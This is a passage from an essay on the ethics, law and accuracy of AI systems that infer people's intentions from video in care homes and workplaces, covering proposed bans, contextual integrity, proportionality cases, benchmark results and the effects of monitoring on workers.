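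### What a ban would cover

These arguments support a ban on some uses of intention inference, and Horiuchi proposes a way to identify them. Under the main test, the law would presume a practice to be prohibited if it met three conditions:

1. The inference concerns a "core attribute", such as mental health, political commitment or intention.
2. The person doesn't know about it, or can't refuse without substantial disadvantage.
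3. Someone uses it to make a major decision about the person, such as one about their job or health care, or to manipulate them by exploiting a weakness.

An employer who secretly scored employees on how likely they were to resign and used the scores to decide promotions would meet all three. Announcing the system wouldn't make it acceptable if people had to agree to it to keep their jobs. The wheelchair user's robot arm would remain legal, because he chose it and nobody is using it to make decisions about him. A bed alarm should also remain legal if staff use it only to check on the patient. Horiuchi would allow narrow exceptions, but anyone seeking one would have to show that it was necessary and that nothing less restrictive would work. The proposal is a provisional legal design, and nobody has tested it.

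A simpler alternative is to ban harmful acts, such as retaliation and manipulation, without restricting the inference itself. Horiuchi considers this the most serious rival to the proposal and agrees that it should prevail wherever the law can define the harmful act directly. At work, though, an employer can give another reason for passing someone over, and the worker may never learn that there was a prediction. If the law banned the prediction itself, an inspector could look for scores or lists of names. This search would be less effective against video-language models, because a manager could ask a question about last month's footage and read the answer without producing a score. The inspector would then need a record of the questions.

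## The case for allowing it within limits

People who would allow intention inference within limits want to regulate its purpose, who receives it and what safeguards apply, rather than ban it, because the same inference can help or harm someone depending on how it is used. For example, a camera system in a care home might infer that an 84-year-old woman is about to get out of bed without help. Their rules would let the system alert a nurse, who could go and steady her, but not her insurer, which might raise her premium.

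### Who finds out

Much of this view rests on a theory called contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, which is different from secrecy. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because doctors are supposed to hear about symptoms. A doctor who repeats them to her employer violates it. What is appropriate depends on the norms of a social context, such as health care or work, and Nissenbaum describes each norm with five parameters:

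- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender, who passes it on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary
- the terms of transmission, such as with consent, in confidence, for sale or under a warrant

A change in any one of them can make a flow inappropriate. Nissenbaum gives the example of a camera in a public place. People can look back at a passer-by, but they can't see who is watching through the camera. The terms have therefore changed, even though the camera's defenders may argue that any passer-by could see the same people.

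The inference "is about to get up unaided" could go to at least three recipients.

| | Night nurse | Landlord or insurer | Care worker's employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Resident | Resident | Resident and care worker |
| Sender | Monitoring system | Care home or software company | Monitoring system |
| Type of information | Need for help | Evidence of frailty | Evidence about someone's work |
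| Terms | In confidence | Sale or sharing, perhaps in secret | Condition of the job |

Nissenbaum would first compare each flow of information with existing norms, then consider the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. The nurse's alert does well by all these criteria. Night staff have always listened for residents getting up, and helping them is part of what a care home is for.

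The landlord or insurer is a new recipient and would treat the alert as evidence of frailty. An insurer has an interest in knowing who is likely to fall, but it could ask the woman on a form, so that she knows what she is disclosing. Sharing the alert with them could also undermine the purpose of care. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away. A resident who expects her insurer to hear about her nights may refuse the camera, and then it can't alert a nurse when she needs one.

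The third flow is the hardest to judge. If a care worker is in the room when the woman starts to rise, a log entry recording that she was about to get up unaided looks like evidence of neglect, even if the worker was letting her practise or the woman had refused help. The employer has a good reason to check the log, since some residents can't report neglect themselves. But workers who expect their employer to judge them on every alert have a reason to keep residents in their chairs. One compromise would be to let the employer see the log only after an injury or a complaint.

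The five parameters don't cover what a recipient does with the information. The nurse could respond to the alert by walking the woman to the toilet or by sedating her, and the information flow would be the same. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. The addition seems necessary for inferred intentions.

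### Permission to film and permission to infer

The woman may have agreed to the camera, but it is less clear which inferences she has agreed to. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses the view that someone who waives privacy over some information also waives it over anything inferred from it. The view has some appeal because nobody can stop a visitor from drawing conclusions.

Nissenbaum disagrees, because being able to infer something doesn't settle who may know it. People may accept that a fitness company holds their weight and step counts. But if a medical insurer acquires that data and predicts who has heart disease, the prediction is health information, and people expect stricter rules for it. She adds that the stricter rules may sometimes have to cover the raw data too. Ammonium nitrate fertiliser is harmless in a field, but in 2011 the United States government proposed that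 buyers of large amounts register, because people had made bombs from it. Similarly, uneventful bedroom footage may need strong protection if a model can detect dementia from it.

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, proposed a legal version of this idea in 2019. It would cover "high-risk" inferences, which either invade privacy or damage a reputation, or are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. An employer's prediction of who will resign would qualify on both grounds. Before using such predictions widely, the employer would have to show three things:

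1. The source data is an acceptable basis for the inference.
2. The inference is relevant to the employer's purpose and acceptable for it.
3. The data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

An employer who wanted to predict resignations from break-room footage would probably fail on the first point, no matter how accurate the software was. The proposal therefore addresses the concern that accurate inferences can do more harm than mistaken ones.

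An employee could also contest an inference afterwards. If it was checkable, such as that she owns her home, she could prove it wrong and have it corrected, but she can't disprove a prediction that she will resign. She could argue that the footage was irrelevant, or explain that she had been leaving early to look after a sick child, but the employer could keep its prediction. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept this because they want to leave private organisations free to make their own judgements. The duty to justify an inference about intentions beforehand would therefore probably protect people more than the right to contest it.

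Wachter and Mittelstadt thought a new right was necessary because the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, treated inferences as "economy class" personal data. People had weaker rights to see, correct or delete inferences about them than data they had supplied, partly because companies could cite trade secrets. The EU's highest court had also said that data protection law was not meant to ensure accurate decisions. Under the law in 2019, an employee might have been able to get footage of herself but would have had little hope of challenging what her employer concluded from it.

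A German law on credit scoring, since replaced, was a precedent for the duty to justify. It required sound methods and relevant data, and prohibited predictions based only on a person's address. But credit scoring is a standing system, which a regulator can examine before it starts. Wachter and Mittelstadt would require justification only before use "at scale", so that companies could experiment first. A manager who asks a video-language model one question about one employee might never reach that threshold.

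### Four tests for one camera

Courts in many countries decide whether an interference with a right is justified by applying a proportionality test. Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, divides it into four stages:

1. Legitimate aim: the measure must serve a goal that is acceptable in itself.
2. Suitability: it must contribute to that goal, at least a little.
3. Necessity: no less intrusive measure would work equally well.
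4. Balance: the burden on the person must not be out of proportion to the benefit.

Checking for less intrusive alternatives before weighing the benefits of monitoring against the loss of privacy avoids unnecessary argument. If better lighting would prevent theft as well as a camera, nobody has to decide whether preventing theft justifies the loss of privacy. This test doesn't apply to absolute rights such as freedom of thought, so anyone who uses it has already rejected the strongest argument for a ban, which is that inferring people's intentions violates such a right.

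A dispute at a Canadian rail yard shows how the test works. Canadian Pacific Railway installed six recording cameras at a maintenance facility in Ontario and pointed them at the doors. Erwin Eastmond, an employee, complained that managers could use them to monitor workers' conduct. The federal privacy commissioner agreed with him in a ruling published as *Employee objects to company's use of digital video surveillance cameras* (2003). The Federal Court of Canada considered the same cameras in *Eastmond v. Canadian Pacific Railway et al* (2004). According to a summary on the law-firm site ehlaw.ca, the court applied the commissioner's four questions, which closely match Möller's stages, and reached the opposite result.

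| Stage | Commissioner | Court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate aim | Preventing theft and protecting staff are proper aims, but the railway had shown no real, specific problem | Past incidents showed a real need |
| Suitability | Unproven, since warning signs might also deter vandals | Useful for deterrence and investigations |
| Necessity | The railway had not properly considered alternatives such as better lighting | Fences and guards would cost too much or disrupt work |
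| Balance | Workers might feel watched even if nobody was watching | Recordings stayed locked away unless someone reported an incident |

If the railway added software to flag people who seemed about to steal, the court's reasoning would no longer apply. Its view of the balance depended partly on nobody looking at the recordings until something happened, but the software would have to analyse everyone who came in. Necessity would also be harder to show, because the ordinary recordings already help to identify thieves. Software that flagged people who seemed about to resign would fail the earlier test of suitability, because it would do nothing to prevent theft.

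Narrow limits can also help justify a camera. Mondaq's *Safety v privacy finding the balance with video surveillance* describes a case in which an arbitrator approved a camera inside a vehicle's cab to check that the driver was alert. Nobody watched live, the system saved only 20-second clips after a triggering event, and the arbitrator found that no less intrusive measure would work. But in remarks published by openparliament.ca, Canada's Privacy Commissioner said that filming truck drivers in their personal time was not necessary for road safety. A camera that is justified while someone is driving may therefore not be justified after they have parked for the night.

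### When the camera is also company

A resident can move out of view of a fixed camera, but a companion robot can follow her into the next room and ask how she is feeling. People tend to treat computers as social actors, a finding that *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (2017) applies to robots. A lonely resident may therefore tell a friendly robot things she would not say to a camera.

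A social robot could intrude even if it stored nothing. *Rethinking privacy in the age of social robots* argues that robot ethicists have focused too much on information, and that privacy also includes the need to withdraw from company sometimes. A robot that simulates company can interfere with that, and sending it out of the room would help in a way that deleting its recordings would not.

A robot can also reveal an inference by acting on it. In *Themes and Research Directions in Privacy-Sensitive Robotics*, Rueben, Aroyo and colleagues (2018) imagine a household robot that does something impolite at a dinner party that it clearly learned from a family member. In a care home, a robot that had learned a resident's routine might bring her walking frame just before she usually goes to the toilet, which is helpful when she is alone but embarrassing when she has visitors. In Nissenbaum's terms,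 the robot is then the sender and the visitors are the recipients. Rueben and colleagues suggest that robots could return to standard behaviour around strangers, or recognise a context and follow its norms, though the second approach would have been entirely new research in their field in 2018.

*Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) proposes five design principles for home robots: data minimisation, stated purposes, limits on use, continuing feedback and participation, and "honest anthropomorphism". Honest anthropomorphism would presumably rule out a robot that keeps filming after it closes its eyes.

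Some evidence suggests that people judge robots by context, as Nissenbaum's theory predicts. For *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 adults in the United States about a home robot that could recognise faces and voices and find its way around. Most had little or no concern about buying one for themselves, though a few disliked the thought of what it might infer about them. Most were worried about a child using it. Most were comfortable with buying one for an elderly relative, but few participants were old enough to be that relative. The robot was hypothetical, so these answers may not predict how people would feel after living with one.

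### Who enforces the limits?

The organisation that wants to watch is usually the first to weigh the competing interests. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes how these can conflict. Clinicians may want detailed data while residents want strict limits on recording, and staff may welcome automation that saves time while families want human contact. The manager who weighs these interests also has a budget to meet. At the rail yard, outsiders examined the railway's judgement only because Eastmond complained, and he could complain because he knew about the cameras. Workers who don't know that a system is making inferences about them can't complain about those inferences.

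Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that organisations should not assess proportionality on their own. They suggest that an outside body could review the assessment, perhaps as part of the impact assessments that European law already requires for risky uses of data. This would help, but outside bodies can also disagree with each other, as the commissioner and the court did about the same six cameras.

Some critics therefore object to the test itself. Tsakyrakis, in *Total Freedom*, argues that proportionality distracts judges from what human rights are fundamentally about. Möller replies that a bad decision shows only that someone made a mistake, and that such critics need to refute the best version of the test. That is logically fair, but it doesn't help an employee who needs to know today whether her employer may score her, which she could find out from a fixed rule. Supporters of limits can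 accept fixed rules for clear cases, such as a ban on secretly scoring how likely employees are to resign, and keep proportionality for doubtful ones.

Once a camera is in place, its owner may also find new uses for it that nobody would have accepted at the start. The railway in Eastmond's case had a second set of cameras, which did not record, for directing trains. The union did not object to them as long as the company used them only for operations, but the company used information from one of them to discipline two employees. In another ruling, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada upheld complaints about a railway manager who had used a camera to watch employees leave the site and established only afterwards that they had left without permission.

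A rule about deleting footage would not have protected the two employees, because there was no footage to delete. Video-language models make drift even easier, since a new purpose may need only a new question. The usual remedy is purpose limitation, which forbids using data gathered for one purpose for an incompatible one. Wachter and Mittelstadt warn that organisations often describe their purposes too vaguely for such rules to have much effect. "Safety" would cover almost anything a care home might want to know, but "alerting night staff when a resident is getting up" would not cover a report on the care worker. Even a narrow purpose needs enforcement, for example through a log of every question put to the system and a rule that bars misused footage from disciplinary hearings. A ban is safer where nobody can check such a log.

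Existing norms may be unjust. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default because she thinks they usually reflect a settled compromise between different interests. She acknowledges the objection that some norms survive because they suit the powerful. Employers have long watched workers who could not watch them back, so at work this default may favour the employer. Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that a practice can become normal without being justified.

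Nissenbaum replies that the presumption is only a starting point, and that examining interests, values and purposes can expose an unfair norm. This works best where people broadly agree on what a context is for. Most people would say a care home exists to look after its residents, which is enough to rule out the flow to the insurer. At work, an employer may say the purpose is output, while employees say it is to earn a living on decent terms. Nissenbaum accepts that purposes are often the most contested part of a context. The employer's version is likely to prevail unless workers have a say in defining the purpose, for example through a union.

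## How accurately AI can read intentions from video

Accuracy matters to supporters of intention inference and to people who want to limit or ban it. Correct inferences can expose people, while mistaken ones can lead to false accusations or make a robot arm reach for the wrong cup. How accurate these systems appear depends heavily on how researchers test them.

### Choosing from five answers

By one measure, AI already infers intentions from video better than people do. IntentVLM, which Rahimi and colleagues presented in April 2026, uses two versions of Qwen3-VL, an openly available video-language model. The larger version watches a video, takes a question about what someone intends, and proposes candidate goals. The smaller version gets the same video and question and the five best candidates, estimates how likely each is, and picks the most likely. Comparing explicit candidates is meant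 to make the system invent fewer answers than one that replies in a single step.

Rahimi and colleagues tested IntentVLM on IntentQA, a collection of videos with questions about why people do things, how they do them, and what they did before or will do next. Each question has five possible answers. In one video a man points at a screen, and the right answer is that he wants a child to look at it. IntentVLM answered 85.15% of the test questions correctly, compared with 78.49% for people.

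That score comes from the choosing step alone, because IntentQA had already supplied the five answers. When IntentVLM had to write its own answers to the test questions, Rahimi and colleagues measured how closely its wording matched the reference answers. It scored 18.91 out of 100 on one measure, while a version trained to answer in one step scored 12.98, so proposing candidates first helped. But an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL with no training on IntentQA scored 19.00. These figures understate how often the answers were right, since "boil the kettle" and "make tea" share no words. Still, they are not evidence that IntentVLM beats people when it has no list of answers to choose from.

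The list of possible answers also makes it easier to guess correctly. In IntentQA, an older text-only model answered the same questions without seeing any video and got 51.55% right, when random guessing would get 20%. Some answers are more plausible than others, so a model that has learned what people usually do can often pick the right one without seeing the person in the video. IntentVLM was also trained on other questions from the same collection, so it may have learned how right answers tend to be worded.

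An employer who asks whether someone is about to steal, take a break or help a customer is also giving the software a list of possible answers, and it will probably do better than it would unprompted. But while IntentQA's choices always include the right answer, the employer's list may leave it out, as the first kitchen calculation left out thirst, so that the software has only wrong answers to choose from.

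Rahimi and colleagues set deception aside, so their result provides little evidence about people with something to hide. They acknowledge that "continuous monitoring may be perceived as surveillance" and call for particular care when filming vulnerable people.

### When nobody supplies the answers

In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured how much a list of possible goals affects AI's accuracy. They had 348 people wear camera glasses and act out short scripts, each built around something the wearer might ask an assistant to do. For example, someone sorting rubbish might want it to look up whether an item can be recycled. Because of the scripts, the researchers knew each person's true goal, which they could only have guessed from ordinary footage.

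Across all 3,477 recordings, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the right goal from four options 88% of the time. When it had to describe the goal in its own words, it earned only 55% of the marks for relevance. Besides the video, it had transcripts of what people said and made-up phone data. In a smaller comparison with closely matched options, people were right 93% of the time and the best model 84%. People acting out a script probably make their goals easier to see than they would in ordinary life, so these scores may overstate accuracy in everyday use.

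*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) later tested stronger models on harder questions. It showed 25 models images and silent video clips and asked 522 questions that most adults can answer at a glance, such as why someone has stopped running after a bus. The models replied in their own words, and another AI model marked the replies against a checklist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the models, at 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. On questions about social understanding, which include people's intentions, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1% and people 89.1%. Without the images and clips, its overall score fell to 6.6%, so guessing helped much less than it had on IntentQA.

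The gap comes partly from how Guo and colleagues chose the questions. They started with 3,466 and discarded any on which reviewers disagreed, so people were bound to do well on the rest. People too would do worse on the less clear cases a manager is likely to face, such as why an employee looked distracted in a meeting.

The gap may also close quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2% on this test, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6%. On a subset of the questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.2% without software tools for inspecting the material more closely and 57.7% with them. Arguments against intention inference that rely on today's error rates could therefore be out of date within a year.

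Some of the difficulty will remain, however good the models get, because the footage doesn't contain the answer. In *EgoIntent*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) divided first-person videos of everyday tasks into 3,014 short steps and stopped each clip just before its outcome became visible. They asked AI models what the person was trying to do, what purpose the step served in the larger task, and what the person would do next. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched the reference answer.

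| Question | People | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the person trying to do? | 78.3 | 59.7 |
| What purpose does it serve? | 73.1 | 56.2 |
| What will happen next? | 60.8 | 45.5 |

These scores cover 320 of the steps. The three human participants thought that 29.1% of the next actions were not reliably predictable from the clip and another 32.8% had several reasonable answers. These actions were only seconds away, in tasks such as cooking and gardening, and the camera had a good view of the person's hands. Predicting whether an employee will resign in the spring is much harder, especially from a camera on the office wall, which has a much worse view.

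Pan and colleagues also found that models made little use of movement. When they shuffled the frames, only one of four models did significantly worse. Three did significantly better with only the last frame than with the whole clip. Adding 15 seconds of earlier footage significantly lowered three models' scores, but each model received only 16 frames in total, so the extra footage left fewer frames for the step itself. Longer recordings reveal more about a person's habits but don't necessarily help a model work out what that person is doing now.

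### Guessing facts about the person

Guesses about intentions often depend on guesses about who someone is. For example, a packed bag by the door means something different for a student in June than for an employee who has just had a bad review. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI infers such background facts in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*. They collected 508 everyday videos that 58 Chinese participants had posted online, and asked AI models to infer the gender, age, education, marital status, income, location and occupation of each video's maker. Sixty people tried to infer the same facts from ten videos each.

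Zhang and colleagues describe the models' abilities as "superhuman". Their most striking example is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which identified occupations from a list of 22 with 76.86% accuracy, compared with 29.88% for the human judges. But the model could also answer "unknown", and did so 96.5% of the time. Accuracy here seems to count only the answers a model gave. On that basis, 1,000 attempts to infer someone's occupation would turn out like this:

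| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 965 | 27 | 8 |
| Qwen-VL-Max, shown whole videos | 245 | 265 | 490 |
| Human judges | 0 | 299 | 701 |

The human judges gave the most correct occupations and the most incorrect ones. GPT-4o mini's advantage was that it usually gave no answer when that was the right response. The 76.86% figure needs some caution because it appears in the paper's text but not in its main table, where the same model scores between 45% and 48% on occupation.

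A model that usually declines to answer can still expose many people when it is run at scale, even though it spares most of those filmed. On a million videos, it would identify about 27,000 occupations correctly and 8,000 incorrectly. The company running it would have a short list that was mostly right, and the people on the list would not know why they were chosen.

Whether an AI is "superhuman" also depends on which people it is compared with. The judges were strangers to the people in the videos and had an average age of 23. They barely agreed with one another, and their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. They guessed that 16% of the video makers worked in marketing or sales, when fewer than 2% did. Colleagues or relatives of the video makers would presumably do much better.

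Zhang and colleagues also tested the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B on shuffled frames. Its accuracy fell by 10.89 percentage points on marital status and by 3.80 on occupation. They take this as evidence that the model follows how behaviour unfolds over time, which would make video more revealing than photographs. The evidence is thin. The model declined to guess marital status about nine times in ten, so the larger drop comes from few answers, and its accuracy on income rose when the frames were shuffled.

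The reasons models gave for their answers were often unreliable. Zhang and colleagues hid objects in the videos to see which ones affected the result. Mobile phones made the models less accurate, even when a model had named the phone as important evidence. In one case, a model inferred that a video maker was a woman partly because the camera moved slowly over stone railings and reflections in water, a style it associated with female creators. A manager who reads a fluent explanation of why someone is "likely to resign" may trust the prediction more without any better reason to.

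The models in this study are several generations old, and other research has had mixed results. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) describes studies in which models inferred people's location, lifestyle and economic status from innocuous images, and built more detailed profiles by combining several images. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) describes a test in which models struggled to recognise specific private details, such as home addresses and credit card numbers.

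### When almost nobody intends it

Suppose a warehouse wants to catch thieves, and an employee intends to steal something on one shift in 10,000. The warehouse buys a detector that is right 95% of the time both ways: it flags 95% of the shifts on which someone intends to steal and clears 95% of the others. After a million shifts, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
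| Intends to steal | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Doesn't | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

There are about 500 false alarms for each true one, so the chance that a flagged employee really intended to steal is 95 in 50,090, or about 0.2%. This again follows from Bayes' rule, with a prior of one in 10,000. Honest shifts are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms, so "95% accurate" does not mean that the detector is right about 95% of the people it flags.

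To produce only one false alarm for each true one, the detector would have to wrongly flag about one honest shift in 10,500, instead of one in 20. If the warehouse added a second detector of the same quality and acted only when both flagged a shift, there would still be about 28 false alarms for each true one, even if the two detectors' mistakes were completely unrelated. In practice the mistakes would be related, because whatever triggered one detector would probably trigger the other.

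Even if a flag is only a reason to look at the footage, at five minutes per review the reviewers would spend about 4,200 hours, or 44 hours for each true alarm. They would also have closely watched footage from almost 50,000 shifts on which nobody intended to steal. An honest employee who worked 220 shifts a year could expect 11 reviews in that time. The detector would probably catch fewer than 95% of thieves, since those who know about the camera will try to look ordinary.

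This argument is much weaker when the intention is common. If 100 of a company's 2,000 employees were planning to leave, an equally accurate detector would flag 95 of them and 95 of the other 1,900, so half its flags would be right. A bed alarm is easier to get right than a theft alarm because a hospital patient may try to get up several times a night. People should therefore mostly fear being falsely accused of a rare intention such as theft, but they should also fear being correctly flagged for a common one such as leaving a job.

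### Blaming the wrong driver

Real systems can make mistakes that the detector's error rate doesn't capture. In 2021 Amazon was fitting its delivery vans with AI cameras made by Netradyne. Six drivers and the owner of a delivery company told Vice that the cameras penalised drivers when another car cut in front of them (*Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make*, 2021). According to an internal document, the camera recorded an event whenever the van was 0.6 seconds or less behind the vehicle ahead. When another car cut in, the camera may well have measured the gap correctly, and the mistake was to hold the van driver responsible for it.

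One driver said the camera recorded a distraction when he turned to check his mirrors before changing lanes. Others described penalties for stop signs that did not exist. These events counted toward weekly scores that affected bonuses for both the drivers and the small companies that employed them. Amazon said its staff manually reviewed every appealed event, but the company owner thought appeals were futile. Some drivers began stopping twice at each stop sign, once for the camera and once where they could see the road. Others covered the lenses with stickers.

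Amazon also said that accidents had fallen by 48% since it installed the cameras. Other changes may explain part of that fall, and seven interviews can't show how often the cameras were wrong. Both accounts could be true, because cameras that sometimes give false warnings can still prevent crashes. A false warning does the driver little harm unless it affects their pay.

These cameras were used to judge visible events that Amazon had defined in writing, and a driver disputing a judgment could at least point to the car that cut in. An inference that someone intends to resign is harder to check, because nobody has defined what that intention looks like.

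Software can also respond to things unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. *SB 947* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on automated decisions at work, describes hiring tools that score job applicants from recorded video. Researchers raised the scores by having the applicant wear glasses or adding books to the shelf behind them. The journalist Hilke Schellmann got consistently high scores while reading an irrelevant Wikipedia entry aloud in German.

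### Predicting people's futures

The most general case against such systems applies with or without video. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) looked at software that uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then makes decisions about that person. They found 47 examples and examined eight of the most consequential, in areas such as bail, hiring, loans and medical care. They identified seven flaws that they think better engineering can't easily fix. Each has a counterpart in software that predicts resignations.

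| Flaw | Example | Predicting resignations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A correct prediction leads to a bad decision | Setting higher bail for people likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely | Denying someone a promotion gives them a reason to leave |
| The software predicts a stand-in | A health tool predicted costs instead of medical need | Past departures include people whose managers pushed them out |
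| The training data comes from elsewhere | A pretrial tool was trained mostly where violent reoffending was far more common | Software from a high-turnover company flags too many people at a stable one |
| The future is hard to predict | A sepsis tool did much worse in hospitals than its maker claimed | A job offer next month isn't in this month's footage |
| Some groups fare worse | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after criticism of racial bias in a similar one | The software treats one group's habits as warning signs |
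| People can't contest the result | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Nobody can prove that they intend to stay |
| People adapt to the system | A proposed kidney-transplant score would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed younger | Employees learn to look settled |

A seller's accuracy figures can be much higher than those from independent tests. Epic, a large American health technology company, said its tool for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure of prediction. The measure is the chance that the software gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Hundreds of hospitals used the tool before an outside study found that it scored 0.63. An employer buying software to predict resignations would probably have only the seller's figures, and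 few employers could run their own study.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people should consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids the seven flaws. Their demand resembles the duty to justify inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed. It is reasonable for predictions that affect someone's job, but Wang and colleagues chose their eight cases for impact, so they can't show how common the flaws are among all predictive systems. People who decide without software also make mistakes, as the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study did, and some of the seven flaws affect human predictions too.

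The critique also applies more strongly to some kinds of intention inference than to others. A bed alarm predicts an event less than a minute away, and the nurse who answers it finds out whether it was right. The hospital can then count the false alarms and adjust the settings. An employer who acts on a predicted resignation gets no such feedback, so the software can keep making the same mistake for years.

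### Who gets misread

An average error rate can hide large differences between people. Suppose that one in 20 employees at the warehouse has a disability that affects how they move, and that the detector wrongly flags 40% of their honest shifts but only about 3% of everyone else's. It still wrongly flags 5% of honest shifts overall. But over 220 shifts, it would flag an honest employee with such a disability about 88 times and an honest colleague without one about seven times.

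These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a difference. Inverse planning assumes how a sensible person would act, and a neural network learns similar expectations from the people in its training data. Someone with poor eyesight may hold an item close to their face to read the label, which could look like hiding it on video. A driver with a stiff neck has to turn further to see a mirror, and might get more penalties for distraction.

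Dementia adds another difficulty, because inverse planning also has to assume what someone believes. A care home resident who walks to the front door every evening may think she is in her old house and going to the kitchen for a cup of tea. Software that assumes she knows where she is would infer that she wants to leave the building, and staff who believed it might lock the door.

Researchers have warned about these errors more than they have measured them. Rahimi and colleagues say that their system may perform worse for groups underrepresented in its training data. Veerabadran and colleagues hope that inferring goals will make technology more accessible to disabled people, but their breakdown of participants covers gender and ethnicity without mentioning disability. The robot arm studies also largely lack evidence from the people who might benefit most.

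Cultural differences raise a similar problem, except that researchers may not know the right answer. Looking away from a supervisor is respectful in some places and seems evasive in others. Guo and colleagues point out that people's readings of emotion and intent depend on culture and can reflect stereotypes. They treat their results as a measure of how far models agree with the people who wrote and checked the questions, whose answers may differ from what the people on camera felt or intended. A model could therefore score 100% and still misjudge a care worker who grew up in another culture. The study by Zhang and colleagues can't show how large the problem is, because its video makers and human judges were all Chinese.

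Before relying on a system, an employer or care home could ask for its error rates among people like those it will film, including disabled people and people from different backgrounds. A home with 50 residents has too few people to measure these rates reliably itself, so it would have to get them from the seller or an outside tester.

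## What being watched does to people

A camera can change how people feel and behave even if its software makes no mistakes and nobody misuses the footage. A driver may sit stiffly all day because of the camera in the cab, and a care home resident may give up her afternoon nap. These effects come from perceived monitoring, the belief or feeling of being watched, whatever the system records. People can therefore feel stressed by a dummy camera, but not by a hidden one until somebody finds it.

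### Stress and output at work

Psychologists have studied the effects of electronic monitoring on workers since the 1980s. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined results from 70 separate samples of people. Electronic monitoring includes audio and computer logging as well as video, so only part of this evidence concerns cameras. Each result is a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when two things are unrelated.

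| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | Chance that a monitored person scores higher than an unmonitored one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 56% |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | 44% |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | 49% |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 55% |

To read the last column, imagine picking one monitored and one unmonitored person at random. If monitoring made no difference, the monitored person would score higher half the time. (The percentages assume equal numbers of both and scores that follow a bell curve.)

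On average, monitored people are slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied, and work no better. A shift from 50% to 56% would be hard to notice in any one employee, but it matters more across a large workforce, particularly if the employer gets no extra output.

Employers often install monitoring to prevent counterproductive behaviour, such as slacking off online and mistreating colleagues. Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees who see monitoring as a sign of distrust may want to get even. But nearly all of the evidence comes from real workplaces, where employers may respond to existing misbehaviour by monitoring people more closely.

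Laboratory studies found no link between monitoring and stress, while workplace studies found a correlation of 0.16. In one laboratory experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes and had little reason to care about being monitored. An employee can lose a bonus or a job, so Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably underestimate the harm. But most workplace studies didn't assign people to monitoring at random, and closely monitored jobs, such as those in call centres, may be stressful even without monitoring.

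The true effect on stress also varied a lot between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with lower stress in roughly a quarter of cases. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, so they can't show how people react to software that describes in words what they are doing.

Feedback seems to make monitoring worse. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when people received feedback on their performance, compared with −0.02 when they didn't. Job satisfaction was also lower with feedback. This suggests that people mind being judged more than being recorded. If workers could see what a system infers about them, a worker could dispute a prediction that she will resign, but she would also be reminded regularly that software is evaluating her.

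An earlier working paper by Ravid, White and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), covered 73 samples and found a stronger correlation between monitoring and stress, of 0.19. By the same calculation as in the table, a monitored person would be more stressed than an unmonitored one about 61% of the time. The correlation didn't differ significantly with the monitoring's purpose, what it targeted, or whether it was continuous.

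Workers' attitudes depended more on how and why they were monitored. Ravid and colleagues found that workers felt better about monitoring that was more transparent and less invasive. Attitudes were worse when employers monitored people to judge their performance. They seemed better when the aim was training, though only three samples covered training and the true effect could be zero. Workers may therefore resent monitoring less when it is used for training, but none of the training studies measured stress, so they don't show that it is less stressful.

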